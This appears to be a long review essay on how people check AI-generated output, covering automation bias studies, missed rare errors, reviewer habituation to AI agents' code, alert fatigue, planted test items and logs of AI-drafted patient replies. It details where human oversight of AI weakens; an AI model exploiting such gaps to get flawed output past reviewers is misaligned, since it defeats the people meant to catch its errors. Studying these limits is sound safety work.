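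In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each read 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks were false, for instance on a harmless widening where an artery branches. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false marks as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

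These results are more encouraging about experts than Dratsch's, but the tasks differ, and with nine readers in total, two or three people could account for the difference between groups. The experiment also tested only whether readers accept a false finding from the AI, whereas the physician in the warfarin case has to notice a danger that the AI never mentioned.

Reviewers may notice an error in AI advice and still act on the advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* asked radiology residents to categorise breast images and recommend next steps. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, the residents still often chose the correct category. But in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed their recommendation to follow the AI. They combined a wrong category with the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations.

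If an organisation tested its reviewers only by asking whether a draft contains an error, it would count those residents as successes, although their patients would have received the wrong management. The measure that matters is what the reviewer finally sends or orders, which Biro and colleagues recorded.

### Which errors reviewers find

The largest of these experiments shows how much the catch rate depends on the type of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a statement above it such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". The scope indicates whether emissions come from the company itself, its purchased energy, or its suppliers and customers. Workers judged whether each figure was correct, using rules printed on the same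 screen. The researchers, not an AI, wrote the statements, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same task.

| Type of error | Share that workers caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right figure for the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Figure that broke one of the printed rules | 31% |

Workers were good at comparing a number with a table but struggled to apply a rule that required understanding. On one table, about 79% of workers also rejected a correct figure from the AI. Only someone who understood two ways of counting emissions from electricity could tell that it was correct.

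These results are evidence against relying on people to catch what filters can't. The reviewers caught most of the wrong digits, which ordinary software could also catch by looking up the figure in the table. Most reviewers missed the violations that depend on meaning, which software handles poorly. The reviewers weren't accountants, though, and specialists would presumably have done better on the printed rules.

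Beck and colleagues also required half the workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the result as evidence of automation bias, because workers who had to do the extra work corrected fewer wrong figures. But they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a regression analysis found no difference. In signal detection terms, the extra work raised the workers' threshold for objecting but left their sensitivity, or ability to tell wrong figures from correct ones, about the same.

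The same incentive exists wherever approving a draft takes one click and fixing it takes five minutes. A clinic could reduce it by letting physicians reject a draft with one click and leave the rewriting for later or for someone else. Going by this experiment, physicians would then catch more violations but also reject more good drafts.

Two other changes had no clear effect. One was a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers, which may have been too small to motivate anyone. The other was whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Seeing three wrong figures in a row didn't make workers more vigilant over the next seven, although the *International AI Safety Report* says that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour.

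Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week or more before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation that did not mention the task. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so sceptical workers may have differed in other ways, and making a trusting person more sceptical might not have the same effect.

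### Research that confirms the wrong answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether looking things up protects people from a model's mistakes. They were studying scalable oversight, which is how people can check AI systems that know more than they do. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language.

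For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer on their own. They then read an answer and argument from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They adjusted their probabilities, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave their final probabilities. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

Researching the model's answers made participants more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people raised their confidence whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A careful reviewer could plausibly make the same mistake. A physician who looks up the ibuprofen dose in the warfarin case will find that 400 mg three times a day is within the limit, and may then trust the reply more, even though its fault is unrelated to the dose.

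Participants ended with about 74% of answers correct, so their research made them no more accurate than copying the model's answer every time would have. They overturned some of the model's mistakes, but about as many of its correct answers. This is a severe test of review, because the participants had no training in most of the subjects. A specialist who already knows that warfarin and ibuprofen are a dangerous combination wouldn't have to search the web for it.

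Ten other people answered the questions with web research and no AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two got 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the model's answers, and two got 50% and 58%. This might mean that the model's answers raised the scores of weak participants and lowered those of strong ones. But the group had only ten people, and the researchers had not assigned them to it at random, so this is only a possibility worth testing.

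Half of the 106 also received a list of research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer. The lists made no significant difference to accuracy. In the first wave of the study, people with the lists got 72% correct, and those without got 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be useful. Guard models improved when they had to check specific facts or risks, but those came from the transcript or from known categories of danger. A list written by the model that made the mistake can easily direct the reviewer's attention away from it.

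### A warning from other models

Qazi and colleagues followed their first trial with a test of a remedy. In Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues:

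- **A general figure.** This gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that physicians would know roughly how far to trust it.
- **A rating for the case.** Three language models from different families rated the recommendation. Physicians saw the average as a number and as a traffic light.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the interval includes effects too small to matter much.

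The traffic light is an output filter in which three models check a finished recommendation. The physician then decides what to do, as in the flagging arrangement. The trial therefore tests a filter and a reviewer together, and the 7.6-point gain doesn't show how much each contributed. A nearly perfect filter with inattentive physicians could produce the same gain as a mediocre filter that made physicians think harder.

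The design can't separate the effects of the two cues either. The benchmark figure may have made physicians more careful in general, or the traffic light may have directed them to the flawed cases. Any coloured signal might also have made them pause. To find out, researchers would need separate groups that saw only the benchmark figure, only the traffic light, or a light with random colours. The random light would also show what happens when a wrong recommendation gets a green light. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students did far worse with failing alerts than with none, so a false green could well be harmful.

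This method may also work less well in ordinary use, because people inserted the errors in the experiment and the three rating models had no particular reason to share them. When a model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text are more likely to share it, as the AI systems that judged synthetic legal images often did. An experiment with naturally occurring errors would be a much harder test of the traffic light.

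The AI can instead withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians missed something that was there. That would be a poor trade for a clinic mainly worried about overlooked dangers. The clinic would also need to tell its physicians that there may still be a problem when the AI gives no answer.

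### Explanations, reflection and judging first

Showing reviewers the reasons for a recommendation doesn't reliably help them spot a bad one, though many designers hope it will. A fluent argument for a wrong answer gives reviewers more reason to believe it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Participants in Recchia's study saw GPT-4's reasoning and still became more confident in its mistakes.

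Showing reviewers arguments for both answers may work better. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four questions with help from an older OpenAI model that was right on three of them. Half the participants read one argument for each possible answer before talking to the model. They were more accurate than the others on the questions the model got wrong, and no less accurate on the rest. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, though. Overall, participants who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference, and neither group scored higher than the model's 75%.

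Two opposing arguments are easy to produce when a question has two answers. For a drafted reply, a second model could write the best case against sending it. In the warfarin example, it might point out that the reply doesn't ask about blood thinners, which is the kind of specific doubt the physician needs. But a model that must always find an objection will also object to good drafts, and physicians may learn to ignore it.

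Forced reflection means making reviewers slow down before they decide, for example by imposing a delay or requiring a written justification. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions slow, deliberate thinking as a possible remedy. The evidence is indirect and not very encouraging. In Beck's experiment, workers who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, though the experiment did not assign anyone to work slowly. Recchia's participants spent 20 minutes on research and grew more confident in wrong answers.

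Sánchez gives a reason why reflection might help less than expected. Lack of knowledge contributes to diagnostic errors about as much as hasty intuition, the commonly blamed cause, and training aimed only at removing biases has had inconsistent results. More time helps only physicians who know about the interaction but haven't thought of it, and who can see the medication list.

Another proposal is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the AI's answer, so that they have an opinion to compare with it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used this order in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, with 40 radiographers and 54 students. Participants looked at X-rays of arms and hands and decided whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heatmap, an overlay showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI, and later the AI's diagnosis with a percentage for its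 confidence. They could revise their decision after each step. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

AI feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. Making their own judgement first did not reliably protect participants from its errors, even when, in some cases, they had also seen that the AI focused on the wrong part of the image.

Recchia's participants also gave a judgment before talking to the model. In the experiment with 192 people, talking to the model multiplied the average odds they gave its answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but the conversation still made them think the wrong ones were more likely to be right.

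Neither study included people who saw the AI's answer first, so judging first may still help somewhat, but the results show that it isn't sufficient. One reason may be that people can keep their original opinion and still let the AI make the decision, as did the residents who categorised an image correctly and then followed the AI's advice on what to do next.

For drafted replies, judging first saves little time, because the physician has to compose an answer before seeing the draft. A faster version would be for the physician to read the patient's message and the chart, write down two or three things that a safe reply must mention, and only then open the draft. In the warfarin case, many physicians would list "ask about bleeding" and would easily see that the draft left it out. None of these experiments tested this version.

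### Experts, stakes and frequent errors

Some researchers think experiments exaggerate automation bias by testing the wrong people. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by working faster and had no expertise or stake in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and three others with experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence than the rest.

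This pattern is a good reason not to apply the results from Beck's online workers directly to a clinic or bank. It also fits the aneurysm study, in which false marks had no visible effect on very experienced readers. But wrong advice clearly lowered the scores of the physicians in the first Qazi trial and the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, who were doing a version of their own work. Expertise seems to reduce the bias but not reliably remove it.

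Reviewers can show little automation bias and still miss many errors. If a reviewer misses an error with AI that they would also have missed without it, the miss is not automation bias, but the violation still gets through. The experts in *EduPanel* caught only 44% of planted errors. For an organisation that needs to enforce a rule, this catch rate is more relevant than whether AI caused the misses.

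Most of these experiments also had far more errors than a usable drafting tool would produce:

| Experiment | Share of AI outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues, scored tables only | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Qazi and colleagues, groups that received flawed advice | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Recchia and colleagues | 1 in 4 (25%) |
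| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 (22%) |

Researchers plant many errors because measuring a catch rate would take thousands of readings if only 1% of drafts were wrong. But frequent errors give reviewers reason to stay alert, so catch rates may be lower in daily work, where errors are rarer. They may also be lower because reviewers have less time in daily work. The physicians in the first Qazi trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and Recchia's freelancers had 20 minutes per question, both far more than most clinics could spare for a routine message.

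Low stakes have the opposite effect, since a physician may read more carefully when a real patient will act on the reply. Paying reviewers is an imperfect substitute for real stakes. Recchia's freelancers earned $17.50 per question, and those in the second wave could earn another $15 for each correct answer, but they too became more confident in the model's mistakes after researching them.

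## Studies of fatigue, rare errors and time per case

Reviewers can miss errors for four reasons. Their attention declines during a long session, they search less thoroughly for things they seldom find, they learn to dismiss warnings after frequent false alarms, and they may have too little time for each item. These problems need different remedies. A break may restore attention, but it doesn't make errors less rare. The evidence is strongest for the effect of rarity, though nearly all of it comes from studies of images, not text.

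### Attention during a long watch

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps for two hours. They had to press a key whenever the pointer made an occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or more in each later half-hour. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for this tendency to become less likely to notice a rare but important event the longer one monitors something. According to *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026), the dominant explanation is that sustained attention gradually uses up a limited mental resource.

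A drafted reply stays on the screen, unlike the signals from Mackworth's pointer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for medical screening, where the image remains until the expert moves on, whereas the signals in vigilance experiments vanish. A physician whose mind wanders for ten seconds can reread the paragraph, but only if they notice that they weren't taking it in.

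There is some evidence that people become less accurate as they judge more text. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers' accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2% over their first ten responses to 60.9% over responses 21 to 30. Their accuracy at recognising AI-written text stayed at about 56%. This might be because judging a text's content is more tiring than judging its origin, or because 56% was already too close to guessing to fall much further. *Interrupting the Chain* describes the decline as exploratory because the analysis pooled everyone's responses and did not account for people who dropped out.

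Changes over months are a different matter, because a night's sleep should cure ordinary tiredness. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects between January and July 2025. They compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth:

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
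| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers check less after many good experiences. They argue that if reviewers had only learned that the agents were reliable, they would have approved more of the agents' code but inspected it just as closely.

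The drop in comments is weak evidence for this, because better code would also produce fewer comments and more approvals, and the study did not measure code quality. Approvals rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which counts against the idea that the agents simply improved. But reviewers who also assign the agents' tasks may learn to write better instructions, and the code they review would then improve with their experience too.

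A second analysis of the same data is less alarming. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for signs that comments had become vaguer or more repetitive. They found no consistent decline in vocabulary, technical detail or suggestions for action, and the average comment was about 17.5 words long at both the start and the end. Reviewers who still found problems evidently described them as well as before, but this doesn't show whether they were looking for problems as often. Approval rates also tended to change before technical detail did, so a manager who waited for comments to become vague would get no early warning.

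It is also hard to tell whether someone is paying attention. Some trains require drivers to press a pedal or button at intervals to show that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reports that drivers can learn to do this automatically, even when they are no longer properly aware of the situation. A box that a physician must tick to confirm having read a draft has the same weakness.

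None of these studies compares a professional's catch rate in the first hour of reading AI drafts with the rate in the fourth. It is reasonable to infer from vigilance research that the rate falls, but the size of the drop is unknown.

### Errors that rarely occur

Reviewers can miss rare errors even when they are fresh and have unlimited time. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

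Researchers think this happens because people who expect to find nothing need more evidence before they report a target, and also stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports the second part, reporting that searchers look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer. People who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times may also miss some targets because they press the key out of habit. In one experiment, they could catch such mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last answer. An "undo" button may therefore help a reviewer who approves drafts quickly.

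Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The effect was no smaller in professionals than in novices. The true shift is probably below 1.8, because the largest effects came from small studies, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the qualifying comparisons.

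In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Rarity may therefore increase the miss rate less for plain errors, such as a missing required sentence, than for subtle ones.

The best evidence from real work comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, so cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

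| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six readers in the laboratory found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible to people who expected to find cancer. The drop in false alarms in the clinic could be due to chance, but it fits a higher threshold. If we take both pairs of rates at face value, sensitivity was also somewhat lower in the clinic, with a d′ of about 1.4 compared with 1.8. Interruptions or time pressure in the clinic, rather than the rarity of cancer, could explain part of the gap. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, because the readers believed they were looking at real patients.

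One kind of error can be rare even when errors in general are not. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a physician who corrects overconfident diagnoses every day could still overlook the one draft in a thousand that recommends ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin.

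It is unclear how far this applies to reading text, because a baggage screener looks for a known shape, while a physician must work out what a sentence means for one patient. The effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more when searchers learned after each image whether they had been right, probably because repeated confirmation that nothing was there reminded them how rare targets are. A physician who approves a draft seldom learns whether it was safe, so the effect may be weaker in a clinic than in most laboratory experiments.

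A reviewer who stops seeing dangerous drafts might instead start objecting to harmless ones. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. When examples of one category became rarer, people expanded the category to include more items.

### Whether a better model makes a worse reviewer

If people miss a larger share of rare errors, a more accurate model will get a less effective reviewer. Improving the model can still reduce the number of errors missed, even as the share missed rises. Evans's radiologists missed two and a half times as large a share of cancers in the clinic as in the laboratory, but cancers were a fiftieth as common in the clinic. In 100 cases, they would miss 0.3 cancers in the clinic, where 1% of cases had cancer, and 6 in the laboratory, where 50% did.

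More generally, let p₁ be the old base rate of violations and p₂ the new one, and let m₁ and m₂ be the reviewer's miss rates before and after the improvement. With the reviewer as the only check, fewer violations get through as long as:

m₂ ÷ m₁ < p₁ ÷ p₂

The improvement helps only if the miss rate grows by a smaller factor than the violation rate falls by. The miss rate can't exceed 100%, so the improvement always helps if p₂ is less than p₁ × m₁. The physicians who reviewed drafted replies missed about two thirds of the erroneous ones. With reviewers like these, a model that cuts errors by more than about a third will reduce the number delivered, even if the reviewers miss every error.

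Making errors rarer is much less certain to reduce the number missed when reviewers are excellent, because their low miss rate has more room to rise. Players in the luggage game missed 8% of common items and 73% of very rare ones, about nine times the rate. If an item went from appearing in 1% of a million bags to 0.15%, and its miss rate rose by that much, the number missed would increase from 800 to about 1,100. This only illustrates how the number could rise, since the miss rates come from different items, most of which appeared in more than 1% or less than 0.15% of bags.

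The clearest drawback of a better model is that reviewers catch fewer violations for the same amount of reading. Suppose the clinic's model improves from 40 violations in 1,000 drafts to 10, and the physicians' miss rate rises from 67% to 90%. Delivered violations fall from about 27 to 9, but the physicians now catch one violation for every 1,000 drafts they read instead of one for every 75. If the clinic still assumes that they catch a third of violations, it will expect fewer than 7 to get through, when 9 actually do.

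Like a better model, an output filter that blocks what it catches makes violations rarer among the outputs a reviewer sees. In the earlier example, violations made up about 0.1% of the outputs that reached the reviewer when the filter blocked the outputs it caught, and about 15% when it flagged them for review. The research on rare targets therefore suggests that a reviewer would be considerably more alert to violations among flagged outputs than among those a filter has passed.

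### Too many false alarms

People respond less to an alarm that is usually wrong, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. False alarms make reviewers dismiss warnings they have seen, unlike rarity, which makes them miss problems.

The most extensive experience comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, interactions and unsuitable doses. Doctors override an alert when they continue with the prescription anyway. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates of 49% to 96%.

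Override rates include alerts that doctors were right to dismiss. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues found that doctors had overridden 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% to be appropriate. If that share held for all the overrides, doctors wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts.

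The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of alert. It was about 92% for allergy warnings and 12% for warnings about kidney function, yet doctors overrode the two types at nearly the same rate, 77% and 78%. An organisation that looked only at override rates would judge the two alerts equally useless, even though the kidney warnings were mostly right.

Justified overrides can still do harm if doctors get into the habit of clicking past every warning. But the similar override rates don't prove that this happened, since doctors may have had other reasons for ignoring advice about kidneys, such as disagreeing with the recommended dose.

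Flags on AI drafts closely resemble these alerts, because both interrupt a busy professional with an automatic judgement that is often wrong. No comparable counts show how often professionals override a guard model's flags and how often they are right to do so, so any estimate of the size of the problem for AI text relies on analogy.

### Too little time per item

The best evidence on how too little time affects reviewers comes from American patent examiners, who decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. An examiner spends about 19 hours on a typical application, and each promotion reduces the time allowed. Frakes and Wasserman compared the same examiners before and after promotion. According to Naito's summary, examiners with fewer hours searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average.

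This design is much stronger than comparing fast examiners with slow ones, who may differ in many ways. Its weakness is that promotion changes more than the hours. A senior examiner also has more experience and usually less supervision, and either could affect how readily they grant patents. However, extra experience alone would be an odd explanation for patents becoming less valid.

Patent examination resembles the review of AI drafts more than mammography does. An examiner reads a long text and must look elsewhere for facts that would count against it, just as the physician in the warfarin case must open the chart. Granting a patent is also easier than rejecting an application, because the examiner must give reasons for a rejection. The main difference is scale. Losing two hours out of 19 differs from losing one minute out of three, and the patent results can't show how many minutes a reviewer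 needs to check a drafted reply.

Studies of people overseeing AI suggest similar behaviour but do not measure catch rates. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents, participants who were short of time put finishing the task ahead of understanding the output. One described checking a few functions and skipping the rest of the code. Another said that when very busy, they might not notice they were working mindlessly. Some of this was deliberate, to save effort for important work. That is sensible if people can tell which outputs matter, but it fails when a dangerous draft looks routine, as the ibuprofen reply does.

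*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which subject experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. This is efficient for common errors but would miss an unusual error in an answer that looked clear-cut.

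Giving reviewers more time does not solve the problem of missed rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. One attempt forced people to respond more slowly, but this did not increase detection. Doubling the time per draft may therefore help reviewers who were rushing, but not those who no longer expect to find anything.

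### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely avoided the decline in attention. But for reviewers of AI text, breaks and rotation are mostly proposals. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too large a share of the agents' code, and taking a second look at long unbroken runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Neither work tests whether these measures help reviewers catch more errors.

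Another drawback of rotation is that someone who reviews for only a week will not learn a model's typical mistakes, as a reviewer who sees its drafts every day may. The unassisted version seems more promising for a clinic, because physicians who regularly write their own replies stay in practice at deciding what a safe reply must contain.

Both works also propose tracking approval rates over time. This takes little effort, but a rising rate could mean either that reviewers have stopped checking or that the drafts have improved. To tell which, an organisation needs some drafts whose faults it already knows.

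### Planted test items

Airports have long tested screeners with software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. Once the screener has responded, the software reveals that the weapon was a test. These tests measure each screener's catch rate and also make weapons seem less rare.

Whether adding test items improves detection depends on how often they appear. Only one of Wolfe and colleagues' seven attempts to improve detection helped. They inserted short bursts of searches in which targets were common and searchers received feedback. This also increased false alarms.

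*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best field test. On a commercial platform, 290 people competed for prizes by identifying cancerous blood cells. A third of the images were test items with known answers, and participants received feedback only on those. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the other images. They appeared in 20% of the test items for some participants and 50% for others.

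With test items at 20%, participants who gave yes-or-no answers or estimated probabilities missed around 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images and wrongly flagged around 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. With test items at 50%, they missed fewer and wrongly flagged more, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The test items had changed what participants expected to find. This mainly shifts the threshold for flagging a cell, so it is worth doing only when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

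An organisation would have to plant many items to have this effect. If violations make up a share p of N drafts, the number of planted violations needed to raise the share to q is:

planted items = N × (q − p) ÷ (1 − q)

To raise the share of drafts with errors from 1% to 10%, a clinic would have to add 100 planted drafts to every 1,000 real ones, which is five hours of extra reading at three minutes each. To reach 50%, it would have to add 980 and nearly double the workload. In the more effective condition of Epping's study, 30% of the images showed cancerous cells, so there is little reason to assume 10% would be enough.

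Planting fewer items is still useful for measurement. Evans and colleagues note that their method of hiding known cases in live work could become a routine audit. With 30 planted errors a month, a clinic could detect a large drop in its catch rate but not a small one. The system would have to stop every planted draft from reaching a patient, even if a physician approves it.

Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers falsely told searchers that they had missed targets. This lowered the searchers' threshold, and in a mammography task it lowered the threshold too far. An employer who did this to physicians would be deceiving them about their performance, and physicians who found out would have good reason to stop trusting the feedback.

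### A second reader

A second reader helps most when the two people read separately and either can stop the output. Suppose each physician catches a third of violations and wrongly rejects 10% of compliant drafts, and that their errors are independent:

| Arrangement | Violations caught | Compliant drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 33% | 10% |
| Two readers, either can reject | 56% | 19% |
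| Three readers, majority decides | 26% | 3% |
| Three readers, any one can reject | 70% | 27% |

A majority vote misses even more violations than a single reader here, because each reader misses most of them. Epping and colleagues found the same effect in data from students who classified blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes missed more as the groups grew from one person to seven. When cancerous cells were more common, individuals caught more than half of them, and groups missed fewer than individuals did.

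The table's figures are too optimistic for arrangements in which any reader can reject a draft, because the rarity of errors affects all readers in the same way. Two physicians who both expect clean drafts will tend to miss the same subtle violations. Working side by side may not help, since pairing searchers was one of the remedies that failed in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments.

Asking readers for a probability preserves doubts that a yes-or-no answer conceals. Epping and colleagues averaged the estimates of nine people, which tended to be too low, and corrected them using the test items:

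corrected log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer. The test items determine α, which stretches or compresses the estimates, and β, which moves them all up or down. When 20% of the test items were cancerous, groups using yes-or-no votes missed 28% of the cancerous cells. With corrections to both the individual estimates and the group averages, groups missed about 9% and wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy cells. Correcting only the individual estimates raised the miss rate to around 60%. Nine readers per draft would be far too many for a clinic's messages but might be affordable for a standard letter that goes to 100,000 people.

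Second readers and planted items also draw on the same staff hours. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared them in simulated breast screening and found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over screening each case twice. If an organisation adds no staff time, a second reader halves the time available for each reading, and the patent study suggests that this could cancel much of the benefit.

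### Fewer but better alerts

An organisation can reduce false alarms by removing the alerts that are usually wrong. Nanji and colleagues' results show why it should choose them by how many of their overrides are justified, not by the total number of overrides. The allergy warnings needed narrower rules, but removing the warnings about kidney function would have been a mistake, because doctors needed to take those more seriously.

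A filter that raises fewer flags will usually catch fewer violations, but the filter and reviewer together can still catch more. In the worked example, the filter flagged 90 of 100 violations and 495 compliant outputs. Suppose a higher threshold reduces these to 80 violations and 99 compliant outputs, which raises the share of correct flags from 15% to 45%. Together, the filter and reviewer then catch more violations if the reviewer's catch rate on flagged violations rises by more than an eighth, for instance from 33% to 38%. The reviewer also has only 179 outputs to read instead of 585, which leaves time to open the chart for each one.

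An organisation can test whether its reviewers would respond that strongly. It can run the filter at two thresholds in alternate weeks, plant the same number of violations in each week, and count how many get past both the filter and the reviewers.

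## Records of deployed review and published failures

Hospitals that use AI drafts log what happens to each draft, so researchers can work out what share staff used, changed or ignored. News stories about failures don't give the total number of AI outputs. But most of the hospital records count clicks and edits, and only a few studies also checked whether mistakes remained in the final text.

### Drafted replies to patients

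*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed audit logs for 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. These logs automatically record what staff do in a health record system. Staff used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients, and changes to the model's instructions raised the share from 12% to 20%. The AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

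NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that the study covered more than 55,000 messages and counted a draft as used when a clinician chose "Start with Draft". The clinician could then rewrite every word. The 19.4% probably refers only to messages that someone answered, because if it referred to all messages, nearly every reply would have begun with a draft. If it does refer only to answered messages, about 4% of all drafts became the start of a reply.

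Low use gives some protection, because an unused draft can't harm a patient, but it isn't evidence that staff catch errors. Staff may have rejected a draft because it was wrong, because it was too long, or because they preferred their own words, and the logs don't record why. The logs also don't record whether the drafts they used were correct.

At one Dutch hospital, the share of replies that used an AI draft depended heavily on how use was defined. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. The software did not let clinicians send a draft directly, so they had to open either the draft or a blank page. They chose the draft for 58% of replies, but only 227 of the 919 replies, or 25%, still shared more than a tenth of their wording with the draft when sent.

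When clinicians kept the text, they typically changed only 18% of the words. They took a median of 153 seconds from last opening the patient's message to sending the reply, compared with 157 seconds when they started from a blank page. The draft saved typing but added reading time. The whole task therefore realistically takes about two and a half minutes, and only part of that time goes to checking the draft.

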